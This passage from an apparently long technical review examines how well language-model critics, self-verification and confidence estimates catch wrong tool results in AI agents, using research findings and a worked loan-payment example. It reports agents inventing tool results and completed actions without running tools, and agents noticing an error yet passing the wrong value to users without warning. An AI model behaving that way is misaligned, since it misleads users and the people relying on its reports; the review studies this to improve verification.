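| The same plus the tool's output, but no reference | Yes, if it calculates the payment itself | Only if something else in the output contradicts it |
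| The full record of calls, arguments and outputs | Yes, by comparing 15 with 30 | Only if something else in the record contradicts it |

### Only the question and a figure

If the critic has nothing to compare the figure against, it has to solve the problem or judge whether the figure looks plausible. Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Tools Fail* with a broken calculator and five models that are now old. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave each one to the models with a wrong result that had a changed digit, an extra or missing digit, or the wrong sign.

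When asked for the answer, the models often copied the calculator's wrong figure and made up reasoning to support it. Their accuracy fell by up to 47 points compared with using no calculator. Warning them that the tool could be wrong helped some of them a lot. With step-by-step reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then added 300 correct results and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. Without a warning or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 were right 92% of the time, and the weakest model, Command-R, was right 62% of the time. The larger models made both kinds of mistake at similar rates, so we can estimate that they accepted 92% of correct results and 8% of wrong ones. A pass from such a critic multiplies the odds that a result is correct by 11.5, compared with 1.84 for the average judge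 in Iyengar's mathematics data.

However, these were short sums. The models were more likely to reject a wrong result when more of its characters differed from the correct one, but the size of the error made little difference. They were much less likely to reject wrong answers above a million. The models also caught more errors in problems they could solve themselves, although the larger models rejected most wrong results even for problems they had failed to solve.

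### A reference text without the answer

A reference text helps only if it contains the correct value. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, by Bhaskar Gurram, shows how wrong the verdicts can be without that value. The agents in this study used simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools, so software could work out afterwards what the tools should have returned.

In the main experiment, the agent wrote its first tool call, and the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value before running it. A weather request for London might become one for Manchester, or a date might move by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram paired each of these runs with a normal run of the same model on the same task, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models.

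A deterministic validator, a program with fixed rules and no language model, checked every run. It tested whether the agent had called the right tools with the right arguments, whether any bookings or orders were correct, and whether the values in the answer matched the recomputed ones. Language-model judges scored the same answers against the benchmark's reference texts.

| Scoring method | Wrong answers in normal runs | Wrong answers with the altered argument | Difference in points | Difference where every call ran without errors |
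|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three language-model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 | +13.6 |

The last column covers the 376 pairs in which the run with the altered argument made at least one tool call and no call failed. The effect is larger in these pairs because a wrong argument can't do any damage if the call never runs, and in about a third of all pairs neither run used a tool.

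The judges missed most of the effect because their reference texts contained no correct values. A typical reference was "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and others repeated the request. None of the 356 references in the normal test sample contained a value that wasn't already in the question. A judge could therefore check that an answer was about the weather in Mumbai, but not whether the temperature was right. The three judges also marked two thirds of the answers wrong in the normal runs. Across the pairs, their verdict changed from right to wrong 118 times and from wrong to right 91 times, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

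A simple text match did even worse. By that measure, altering the argument reduced wrong answers by 3.2 points, because an answer about the wrong city still shares words with the reference.

Three human annotators had the same difficulty when they labelled 100 answers from the altered runs using the same descriptions. All three agreed on 91 answers. The validator could check 85 of the 100, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. The recomputed values supported the validator in 16 of these cases and the annotators in none, and two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. In four others, the agent had correctly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, but the annotators marked it wrong because the reference assumed the action had happened.

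The annotators accepted 13 of the 61 answers that the validator marked wrong. They agreed closely with each other, but this showed only that they had read the descriptions the same way.

The validator can also be questioned, because Gurram developed its rules while looking at parts of the same data and a single person settled the 18 disagreements. The results show that a judge can't supply evidence that its reference text lacks. They don't show that language models make poor judges in general, since no judge received the recomputed values. References can also be wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, the benchmark's stored list of correct tool calls contradicted the user's request.

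### Results from tools that never ran

Some answers in Gurram's study reported a tool result although no tool had run. Gemini-2.0-Flash was the most striking case, scoring 63.4% on the text match but 5.6% with the validator on the same 306 normal runs. It ran no tool in 94% of these runs, and in 51% it reported values or completed actions that it had no basis for. Across the study's 13 models, such invented results appeared in 0% to 42.5% of altered runs, and these are minimum estimates.

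The missing tool calls were partly due to the agent software, which let a model write a tool request and a final answer in one response, then accepted the answer without running the request. This explains 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs that were meant to include an altered argument but made no tool call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface.

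An invented tool result can be on topic, plausible and in the right format, so a critic that sees only the question and answer is unlikely to catch it. If the critic also has a log of the tool calls that ran, it can see that the tool was never called.

### The tool's output

When the critic also receives the tool's output, it can check the answer for copying errors and invented figures. Sinha's GPT-4o-mini judge performed this kind of check, and in one version of that paper it missed a third of the unsupported answers. Even a perfect comparison can't expose an error that was already in the tool's output.

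Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents questions about small data tables, such as which store had the highest revenue. Their software altered the tool's output, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but left the table unchanged. On 118 tasks, the success rate of GPT-5.4-mini fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, depending on the agent framework.

A smaller experiment separated the effect of new evidence from the effect of reviewing. On 24 tasks, each run twice, a model reviewed an earlier attempt that relied on altered output. It reached the right answer in 47 of 48 cases when it had correct new evidence, and in none when the new evidence was also altered. Starting again from scratch gave 48 of 48 and 0 of 48. Reviewing therefore added little when the source stayed wrong, though the task format was simple and the near-perfect scores may not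 carry over to harder questions.

Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which later outputs could be wrong too. In 101 of them, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the wrong answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check returned altered data.

A critic can also miss an error caused by incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that received only half the rows of a sales table. It reported total revenue of $32,000, the correct sum of those rows, when the true total was $48,750. A critic that compared this answer with the tool's output would find that they agreed.

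### The full record

A critic with the full record can compare each argument in a tool call with the user's question. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this. Each example contains the first few steps of a task, including the tool calls and their outputs, and the last step may contain an error. The agent may have chosen the wrong tool, named a tool that doesn't exist, left out a required argument or entered a wrong value. In other examples, the tool fails, for instance because a connection times out. The benchmark has 1,490 basic examples and 1,250 harder versions with long conversations, extra tools, messy questions or worse documentation.

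A model has to detect whether the last step was wrong, name the type of error and write a corrected call. If the tool has failed, the model should retry a few times and then move on or ask the user. Among 14 models, GPT-4o had the best overall score, 69 out of 100. It scored 79 for detecting errors, 70 for naming the type and 80 for correcting the arguments. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest detection score, 86. Weaker models often flagged correct steps as errors.

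The overall score is a poor measure of how well models catch wrong results, because 45% of it depends on what a model does after a tool has failed repeatedly. The detection scores also combine obvious errors with subtle ones. A call to a tool that doesn't exist usually produces an error message, while a call to the wrong tool with valid arguments may not. Huang and colleagues found that models had more trouble recognizing the second kind of error. The wrong loan term is an error of this kind, since 15 years is a valid term.

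Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the affected result as a problem. The models did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked.

If we count each reported problem as a rejection, these agents accepted 73.2% of correct results and 41.2% of wrong ones. A pass would then multiply the odds that a result is correct by only 1.78, which raises confidence from 80% to about 88%. Telling agents to check every result made no clear difference in the one model family given that instruction.

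Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found even lower rates with ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They changed one value in records of real e-commerce workflows and had each model continue from the same point. The models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks with the correct value, but only 28% to 40% with the wrong one. They noticed the error in only 21% to 34% of cases. This measure is stricter than Kraishan's because a model had to both identify the problem and act on it.

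The models noticed about a third of the numbers that had moved into a different range, but only 10% to 12% of the wrong categories. In one example, a profile tool labels a user's main interest as "blockchain" because one of the football videos the user watched mentioned it. The label is valid in itself, and only the user's viewing history shows that it is wrong.

A separate critic with access to the record won't necessarily do better. In an early version of their system, Kaynar and colleagues had a second language model decide whether an agent's final answer was made up. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. They attribute this to the model judging correctness without any way to verify it.

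They replaced most of that judgement with checks in code, and kept a language model to supervise the agent's steps and to catch answers to the wrong question. Across all runs with a faulty tool, the share that ended in a wrong or unsupported answer fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tool had returned incomplete data, the share fell proportionally much less, from 38.3% to 32.1%. The supervisor ran only after an error message, and incomplete data usually didn't produce one.

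### When a model notices the error but answers anyway

A critic can also notice a problem and still let the wrong value through. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes agents that questioned a tool's output and mentioned the correct value, but gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

In the RITE experiment, a model could recover the correct value by calling the original tool again. Among runs in which the model noticed the error, 66% succeeded when it repeated the call and 39% when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues then added a step in which the model had to consider whether each result was trustworthy before using it. All three models they tested noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates improved much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

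Agents tend to give a figure even when they don't have a good one, which is part of the problem. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examined 15 public research databases that programs can query. Eleven accepted at least one plausible mistake without reporting an error, for example by ignoring a filter with a misspelled name. The result looked like an answer to the request but covered the wrong records.

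When the software warned agents about such a result, 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%. When the software withheld the suspect value, 1.7% were wrong. Agents made fewer errors because they declined to answer, not because they found the right value. For a payment or a medical dose, declining is usually better than giving a wrong figure. A critic's rejection should therefore block the figure, because an agent may ignore a warning attached to it.

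### Ranking several answers

Other research tries to get more information from the critic's score. When a language model rates an answer from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each rating and normally writes the most likely one, which discards the other probabilities. Suppose that for one answer the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a rating of 5 and 0.3 to a rating of 4, while for another it gives 0.55 to a rating of 5 and 0.45 to a rating of 3. It would write a 5 for both, although the second rating is less certain.

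Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the average rating instead, weighted by these probabilities. In the example, the first answer gets 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 and the second 0.55 × 5 + 0.45 × 3 = 4.1. Their full formula is

R = 1/(C × K) × Σ p(v) × φ(v),

where p(v) is the probability of a rating v and φ(v) its numerical value. The sum covers every rating on the scale, C separate criteria and K repetitions. In most experiments, they used 20 possible ratings, eight repetitions and three criteria. For programming tasks, the criteria were whether the attempt met the requirements, whether the output had the expected format and whether the logs were free of errors.

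The method was tested on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. The verifier compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. An ordinary judge gave both the same rating in 26.7% of comparisons, while the weighted score produced no ties. Using 20 ratings raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%, and combining the three criteria gave 78.3%.

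The method also helped to choose among several attempts. GPT-5.5 completed 83.1% of the tasks on average. When it made five attempts at each task and the verifier picked one, 86.5% of the picks were correct. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. The gain was similar on medical tasks, from 70.2% to 73.3%, and slightly smaller on software repairs, from 76.1% to 78.2%.

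But choosing the best of five attempts does not confirm that the chosen one is correct. In 7.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, all five attempts failed, and the verifier still picked one. In another 5.6%, it picked a failed attempt although a successful one was available. The top-ranked attempt succeeded only 3.4 percentage points more often than an average attempt.

In one example, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same data. The agent checked its result against the original query in one attempt, which succeeded, but never did so on the real database in the other, which failed. Over 100 evaluations, a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 rated the successful attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The finer weighted score, with 20 ratings, put the successful attempt first 77 times and the failed one first 23 times. Tossing a coin for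 each tie would have put the successful attempt first about 56 times, so the finer score was clearly more useful for choosing between the attempts. But many of the ties were 5 against 5, so the judge often gave the failed attempt full marks.

Even a verifier that ranked every pair correctly might have no usable cutoff. Suppose the right answer to the loan question scores 0.95 and a wrong one 0.90, while the right answer to a harder question scores 0.70 and a wrong one 0.60. The verifier ranks both pairs correctly, but any cutoff low enough to accept both right answers also accepts the wrong loan payment.

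Kwok and colleagues report one test of the scores' absolute accuracy, in which the method brought an existing model's ratings of robot videos closer to people's ratings. For agents' tasks, they tested whether the score rises as the work advances and could therefore indicate progress. The correlation between step order and score was 0.85 in successful attempts and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that an agent is heading for a correct result. To accept or reject a single answer by its score, a developer would still have to choose a cutoff and measure the false acceptance rate at that cutoff.

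### What stronger models change

Most of the critics above judged a figure they hadn't worked out themselves. A model that can solve the problem can instead calculate the answer and compare it with the tool's result, without needing a score. For the loan question, it would apply the payment formula to the user's amount, rate and term, get $1,438.92 and reject $2,025.26.

A stronger model can check more questions this way. Its verdict also doesn't depend on a stored reference, which can be wrong. Gurram found wrong references for more than a third of the tasks that the validator could check.

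A match between two separate calculations can be much stronger evidence than a high rating. Suppose the critic calculates correctly in 98% of cases and accepts an answer only if the figures match. It would accept a wrong answer only if it reached the same wrong figure. If that happened for one wrong answer in a thousand, a pass would multiply the odds that the answer is right by 980. But if unclear wording led the critic to the same mistake for a quarter of the wrong answers, a pass would multiply the odds by only 3.9, raising confidence from 80% to 94%. The benefit depends on how often the agent and the critic share an error, which a developer can't infer from the critic's accuracy alone.

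A model that could catch a wrong tool result may still not check it. In the broken-calculator experiment, models copied wrong results for sums they could have done correctly without the tool. Kraishan compared three models that reason at length before answering with ordinary versions from the same families, and the reasoning versions' rate of noticing faults was 9.3 points lower. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion, and one of the reasoning models had trouble with the tool-calling format. The stronger models did have an advantage in the RITE experiment, where Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 kept just over half of their normal success rate when a value was wrong, while the eight open models kept 39% on average. More capable models released since then may notice more.

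Sun and colleagues suggest having the model work out its own answer first and then compare it with the tool's output, which keeps the model from simply copying that output. The critic should also start from the user's question rather than the recorded arguments, because those arguments may contain the mistake.

Recalculating a result works only if the critic has the necessary data. Even a very strong critic can't use reasoning alone to work out this morning's price, a patient's current medication or Lyft's revenue for a particular year. It has to look these up, preferably in a different source from the one the agent used.

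Developers can often tell from a critic's response whether it recalculated anything. A rating of 9 out of 10 doesn't show how the critic reached it. But if the critic returns its own payment figure and the inputs it used, ordinary software can compare the figure with the agent's and the inputs with the arguments in the tool call.

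## Is a model a reliable judge of its own answer?

In the simplest design, called self-verification, the model that produced the answer also acts as the critic. In Jin and colleagues' tool-calling system, for example, the model that chooses the tool and writes the request also gives the verdict by default. This requires no second model, but the model may miss an error for the same reason it made it.

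### How a model can repeat its own mistake

Suppose a user writes, "I borrowed $240,000 over 30 years at 6% and have 15 years left. What is my monthly payment?" The payment is $1,438.92, because it stays the same for all 30 years. A model that takes 15 years as the term gets $2,025.26. If the same model recalculates the payment as a check, it may well misread the sentence in the same way, get $2,025.26 again and treat the match as confirmation.

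Slips, such as swapping two digits, are easier to catch. The model probably won't make the same slip twice, so a second calculation should expose it. The table shows invented numbers for 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

| Cause of the error | Wrong answers | The same model misses | A different model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread question | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Slip in calculating or copying | 4 | 1 | 1 |
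| Total | 10 | 7 | 2 |

The same model misses 70% of the errors, so 7% of all answers are wrong but accepted. The different model misses 20%, so 2% of all answers are wrong but accepted. If both critics accept all 90 correct answers, precision is 92.8% with the same model and 97.8% with the different one. A second round of self-verification might catch the remaining slip, but it would miss the six misreadings again.

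Running the check in a new conversation helps only partly. The agent's reasoning can make a wrong answer look plausible, and a new conversation keeps that reasoning out of the critic's context. But the critic still has whatever tendency led to the misreading.

### The dispute over self-correction

When GPT-4 was new, many researchers expected language models to improve their answers by criticizing and rewriting them. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) trace this optimism to a classical idea in computer science that checking a solution should be easier than finding one.

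Jie Huang and colleagues tested self-correction without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues describe the results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), reporting that GPT-4 and Llama-2 both did worse on school mathematics and common-sense questions after reviewing their answers. Some revisions turned right answers into wrong ones, and others kept the original mistake. Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy.

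Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three kinds of puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. In the first, GPT-4 had to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In the second, it had to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. In the third, it had to plan a sequence of moves. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticized it in a separate request and tried again if the critique found a fault, for up to 15 rounds.

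GPT-4 did worse in almost every domain when it critiqued its own solutions than when it had no critic. It often rejected correct solutions, and the replacements could be wrong. Performance improved substantially when a program that correctly checks solutions replaced GPT-4 as the critic.

The level of detail in the program's feedback had little effect on the result. Most of the gain remained even when GPT-4 received no feedback and was only asked the original question again until the program accepted an answer. The benefit therefore came mainly from the program correctly accepting or rejecting answers, not from its explanations. A long, specific critique from a language model is not in itself evidence that its verdict is right.

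### How correct labels can hide a critic's mistakes

Some early successes depended on information that a working agent doesn't have. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (Tan, Seng and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a critic for numerical questions about text and tables in company reports. Fatemi and Hu had reported gains of 5.2% and 3.8% on two sets of such questions. But they ran the critic only on answers that the correct labels showed to be wrong, so it had no chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

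Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and its critic corrects 20% of the wrong answers it reviews but makes 9% of the right ones wrong. If labels identify the wrong answers, the critic reviews only those 300, and the number of correct answers rises to 760. Without labels, it reviews all 1,000 and also makes 63 right answers wrong, so the number of correct answers falls to 697.

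Tan and colleagues ran the critic on every question and found much the same pattern. The table shows average accuracy on the two sets, TATQA and FinQA.

| Method | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons step by step | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| Critic reviews the answer, model revises it | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| Critic keeps the answer if "very confident" | 69.1% | 79.3% |
| Software recalculates the model's equations, model revises | 77.7% | 82.6% |

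The ordinary critic changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In one example, the question asked for the change in "Other assets", and the model correctly subtracted $9,521 from $18,111 to get $8,590. The critic switched to the "Total other assets" row, which gave $29,215. This resembles the Lyft error, in which a tool reported a real figure for the wrong quantity.

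The third method depends on how well the model can tell which answers deserve confidence. Tan and colleagues report how often confident and unconfident answers were right. From these figures, we can calculate that the models were confident about 86% to 95% of the right answers and 63% to 84% of the wrong ones, across four combinations of model and question set. A statement of confidence therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.1 to 1.4. If 80% of all answers are right, a confident one is right at most 85% of the time.

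Both models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But the flaw in the earlier comparison doesn't depend on the model, because any test that shows a critic only wrong answers will exaggerate the critic's value.

### Planning tasks where self-critique worked

The best evidence for self-critique comes from Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They used planning problems such as Blocksworld, in which a model must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. The same model wrote a plan, criticized it and revised it until it accepted the plan or ran out of attempts. A separate program scored the final plans, but the model never saw the scores.

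On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. With three to seven blocks, Gemini improved from 57.2% to 79.5%. On a hard set of delivery-planning problems, Gemini improved from 18.9% to 32.8%, so about two thirds of its plans still failed. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

Extra attempts account for part of these gains, but retries help only when the critic accepts good plans more often than bad ones.

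Bohnet and colleagues attribute their success largely to the instructions. The critic received the rules for every action and went through the plan one action at a time, checking whether the rules allowed it and then writing down the new arrangement of the blocks. This gave the model a procedure to follow, where a more general prompt would only ask whether the plan looked right. A majority vote of five critiques brought the result close to a perfect checker's. Voting helped Iyengar's mathematics judges much less, perhaps because errors in following a fixed procedure are more random than errors of understanding.

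These results could also differ from Stechly and colleagues' because the Gemini and Claude versions were newer than the GPT-4 version. But both findings can be true if self-critique works when the task supplies explicit rules and the model can follow them reliably.

For a loan calculation, a similar procedure would have the critic compare the loan term in the question with the one in the tool call. This still depends on reading the question correctly, so it would fail for the user with 15 years left if the critic copied the 15 from the question as the loan term.

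### Checking by another model family

A broader comparison suggests that using a different model as the critic often helps. Lu and colleagues studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles, general knowledge and science. They compared self-verification with checking by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. The main comparison used the 21 models that had received further training after learning to predict text.

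Verifier gain is the rise in precision over the solver's own accuracy. It was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Larger and more accurate models were usually better at judging answers overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The more accurate models accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

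To study why, Lu and colleagues compared the solutions of pairs of models, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This held among 24 pairs of models from the same family and among 108 pairs from different families. A second measure, based on the probability one model assigned to another's text, showed the same trend.

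Models from differently named families may still solve problems in similar ways. Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company made both. It is safer to compare candidate critics by how often they accept the agent's wrong answers than by family name.

Training the Qwen3 models to reason greatly improved their answers, but it widened the gap between how well they critiqued other model families and how well they critiqued themselves. They became better critics of other families, but they accepted more errors in their own answers and gained less from self-critique than before.

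Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little because they already check themselves while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that writes such a phrase has started a check, but the check may not be any good, and four model families are too few to establish the cause.

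The explanation also fits the invented table above. If the model rechecks its work before answering, it fixes three of the four slips, leaving seven wrong answers. Those seven contain the errors it can't detect, so another check by the same model finds almost nothing. A different model could still catch five of the six misreadings. A small gain from self-verification can therefore mean that the model has already made the corrections it can.

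Checks also produced larger gains in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions of fact. A critic can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question.

The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, and they judged single answers without tools. The results are a good reason to try a critic from a different model family, but they don't show how much one would improve a current agent.

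### Strong models checking their own proofs

Results for larger commercial models are more mixed. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 solutions to recent mathematics competition problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps as right or wrong, and the same three models then tried to mark them too.

Going by the averages that Pandit and colleagues report, GPT-5 and Gemini each accepted about a fifth of the wrong steps, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted more than half. All three accepted at least 88% of the correct steps.

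Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in any other model's. It also accepted 93% of its own correct steps, compared with 85% of GPT-5's. These results suggest a bias towards its own work, although the errors in Gemini's proofs may have been harder to find, since GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors there. A clearer test would be whether Gemini's detection rate drops more than GPT-5's when both check Gemini's proofs instead of other models'.

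GPT-5 did not do worst when judging its own proofs, so the pattern in Lu and colleagues' study doesn't hold for every model. Pandit and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is the more reliable critic of its own work.

They also found that models judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote them correctly. That is a low standard, because a critic that accepts everything agrees with the experts on every correct step, so its score equals the share of steps that were correct. To do better, a critic only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

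Longer reasoning improved the checks. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61 at its lowest reasoning setting and 75 at its highest, on a measure that combines the detection of right and wrong steps. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks made almost no difference. A developer with only one model available would do better to run one check with longer reasoning than to combine many quick ones.

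### Predicting success on agent tasks

An agent can also state how likely its result is to be right, and software could accept results above some level of confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult changes to real software. Each model wrote a patch, or proposed code change. A separate agent running the same model then explored the changed code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. This agent could read files but couldn't run the tests.

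The table compares these estimates with the results. It also includes estimates made before any attempt and estimates from agents told to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before any attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
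| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The estimates were far too high, but that is the easier problem to fix, because a developer who knows that an estimate of 73% corresponds to a success rate of 35% can rescale it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling reduced the average gap between estimated and actual success from 42 percentage points to 1.

Rescaling doesn't improve the AUROC, however, because it leaves the estimates in the same order. With an AUROC of only 0.58, the rescaled estimates would be close to 35% for almost every patch, which is accurate on average but does little to help decide which patches to accept.

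Accepting every patch that the agents gave at least a 70% chance of being correct would have let through 72% of the failed ones. Telling the agents to find bugs reduced this to 45%. One of the failed patches added a field to a list of data to retrieve. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct, but the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output and gave it 25%.

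For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so the agent became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. For the other two models, estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones. The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

Estimates made before any attempt separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch. A finished patch may look convincing and draw attention away from what makes the task hard. But with only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after seeing the patch runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

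Watching the work in progress didn't help much either. Claude's estimates fell during 97% of the tasks and GPT's during 71%, but they fell by similar amounts whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

These results also suggest that switching to another company's model won't reliably prevent overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and every pairing of judge and patch author was overconfident. Before any attempt, the three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Models from different companies can make the same mistake when a task looks easier than it is.

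*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) found a similar weakness in data analysis. A supervising agent estimated how often repeating an analysis, with slightly different reasonable choices, would give a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the results of actual repeats was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was none, so the estimates were less informative when the conclusion had no basis.

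### Confidence from the model's own probabilities

Software can also estimate a model's certainty from the probabilities it assigns to the words it writes, instead of asking it for an estimate. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such measures on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where agents had to use tools and follow company rules. For four open models, one measure of average certainty had an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.84 on the airline tasks, but only 0.37 to 0.61 on the shop tasks. With three of the four models, measured certainty in the shop tended to be higher for failed attempts than for successful ones.

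Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as an outside judge, scored 0.66 to 0.90 on the shop tasks and 0.52 to 0.73 on the airline tasks. It was clearly more reliable than the agents' own certainty on the shop tasks, but less reliable for two of the four agents on the airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the individual airline figures are rough.

Word probabilities partly reflect how common the text is. In an example from the study, a model gave low probabilities to correct tool calls, probably because their format is rarer than ordinary sentences. Oh and colleagues reduced this effect by comparing each probability with the one from an earlier version of the same model. This raised the AUROC to between 0.66 and 0.87, which is useful for ranking attempts but still too low to confirm a result.

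### When low confidence is informative

Stated confidence is more informative for search agents. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues) found that open models searching the web were much more accurate when they stated high confidence, and almost never right when they stated low confidence. This may be because a failed search often leaves an obvious gap, while a wrong patch can look complete. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to reject an answer or search again, but high confidence is a weaker reason to accept one, because high-confidence answers can be much more accurate than the rest and still be wrong quite often.

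A model can also get a good overall score just by recognizing which tasks are easy. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at an easy task, always states 90% confidence and succeeds nine times. It then makes ten attempts at a hard task, always states 50% confidence and succeeds once. The AUROC across all 20 attempts is 0.90. But within each task the AUROC is only 0.5, because every attempt has the same stated confidence, so that confidence can't be used to pick out the one failure on the easy task or the one success on the hard task.

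*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore measures AUROC separately within each task. It also compares attempts only at the same step, since confidence may rise just because an attempt is nearly finished. The within-task score is the relevant one for a critic that has to choose between $1,438.92 and $2,025.26 as answers to the same loan question.

In a long task, accurate confidence in each step is not enough to determine confidence in the final result, which also depends on whether errors are linked. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 60% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors in real agent runs were linked. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence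 did not consistently predict success better than a count of the steps so far. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

Lin and colleagues point out that some of the uncertainty comes from tools and changing surroundings, which a model can't estimate by examining itself. For example, if the loan calculator uses an outdated interest rate, nothing in the agent's reasoning would lead it to lower its confidence.

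## Which checks can confirm a number?

A critic needs something from outside the model, such as a separate calculation or another data source, to find errors that the model can't detect by examining itself. But some outside checks repeat the agent's mistake. The table shows nine checks on the wrong loan answer, $2,025.26, which the agent got by entering 15 years instead of 30.

| Check | Verdict | Reason |
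|---|---|---|
| Match the answer to the calculator's output | Pass | Both give $2,025.26 |
| Rerun the logged call | Pass | The log contains the 15 years |
| Compare the payment with the first month's interest | Pass | $2,025.26 is more than $1,200 |
| Check the units | Pass | The rate is per month and the term is in months |
| Double the loan and see if the payment doubles | Pass | It becomes $4,050.51, twice as much apart from rounding |
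| Use a second calculator with the logged arguments | Pass | It also works with 15 years |
| Compare the logged term with the question | Fail | 15 is not 30 |
| Use a second calculator with the values in the question | Fail | It returns $1,438.92 |
| Pay off the loan described in the question | Fail | The debt is gone after 180 payments, not 360 |

The checks that reject the answer all use the 30-year term from the question. Those that pass it either take the term from the log or don't compare it with anything.

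### What each check establishes

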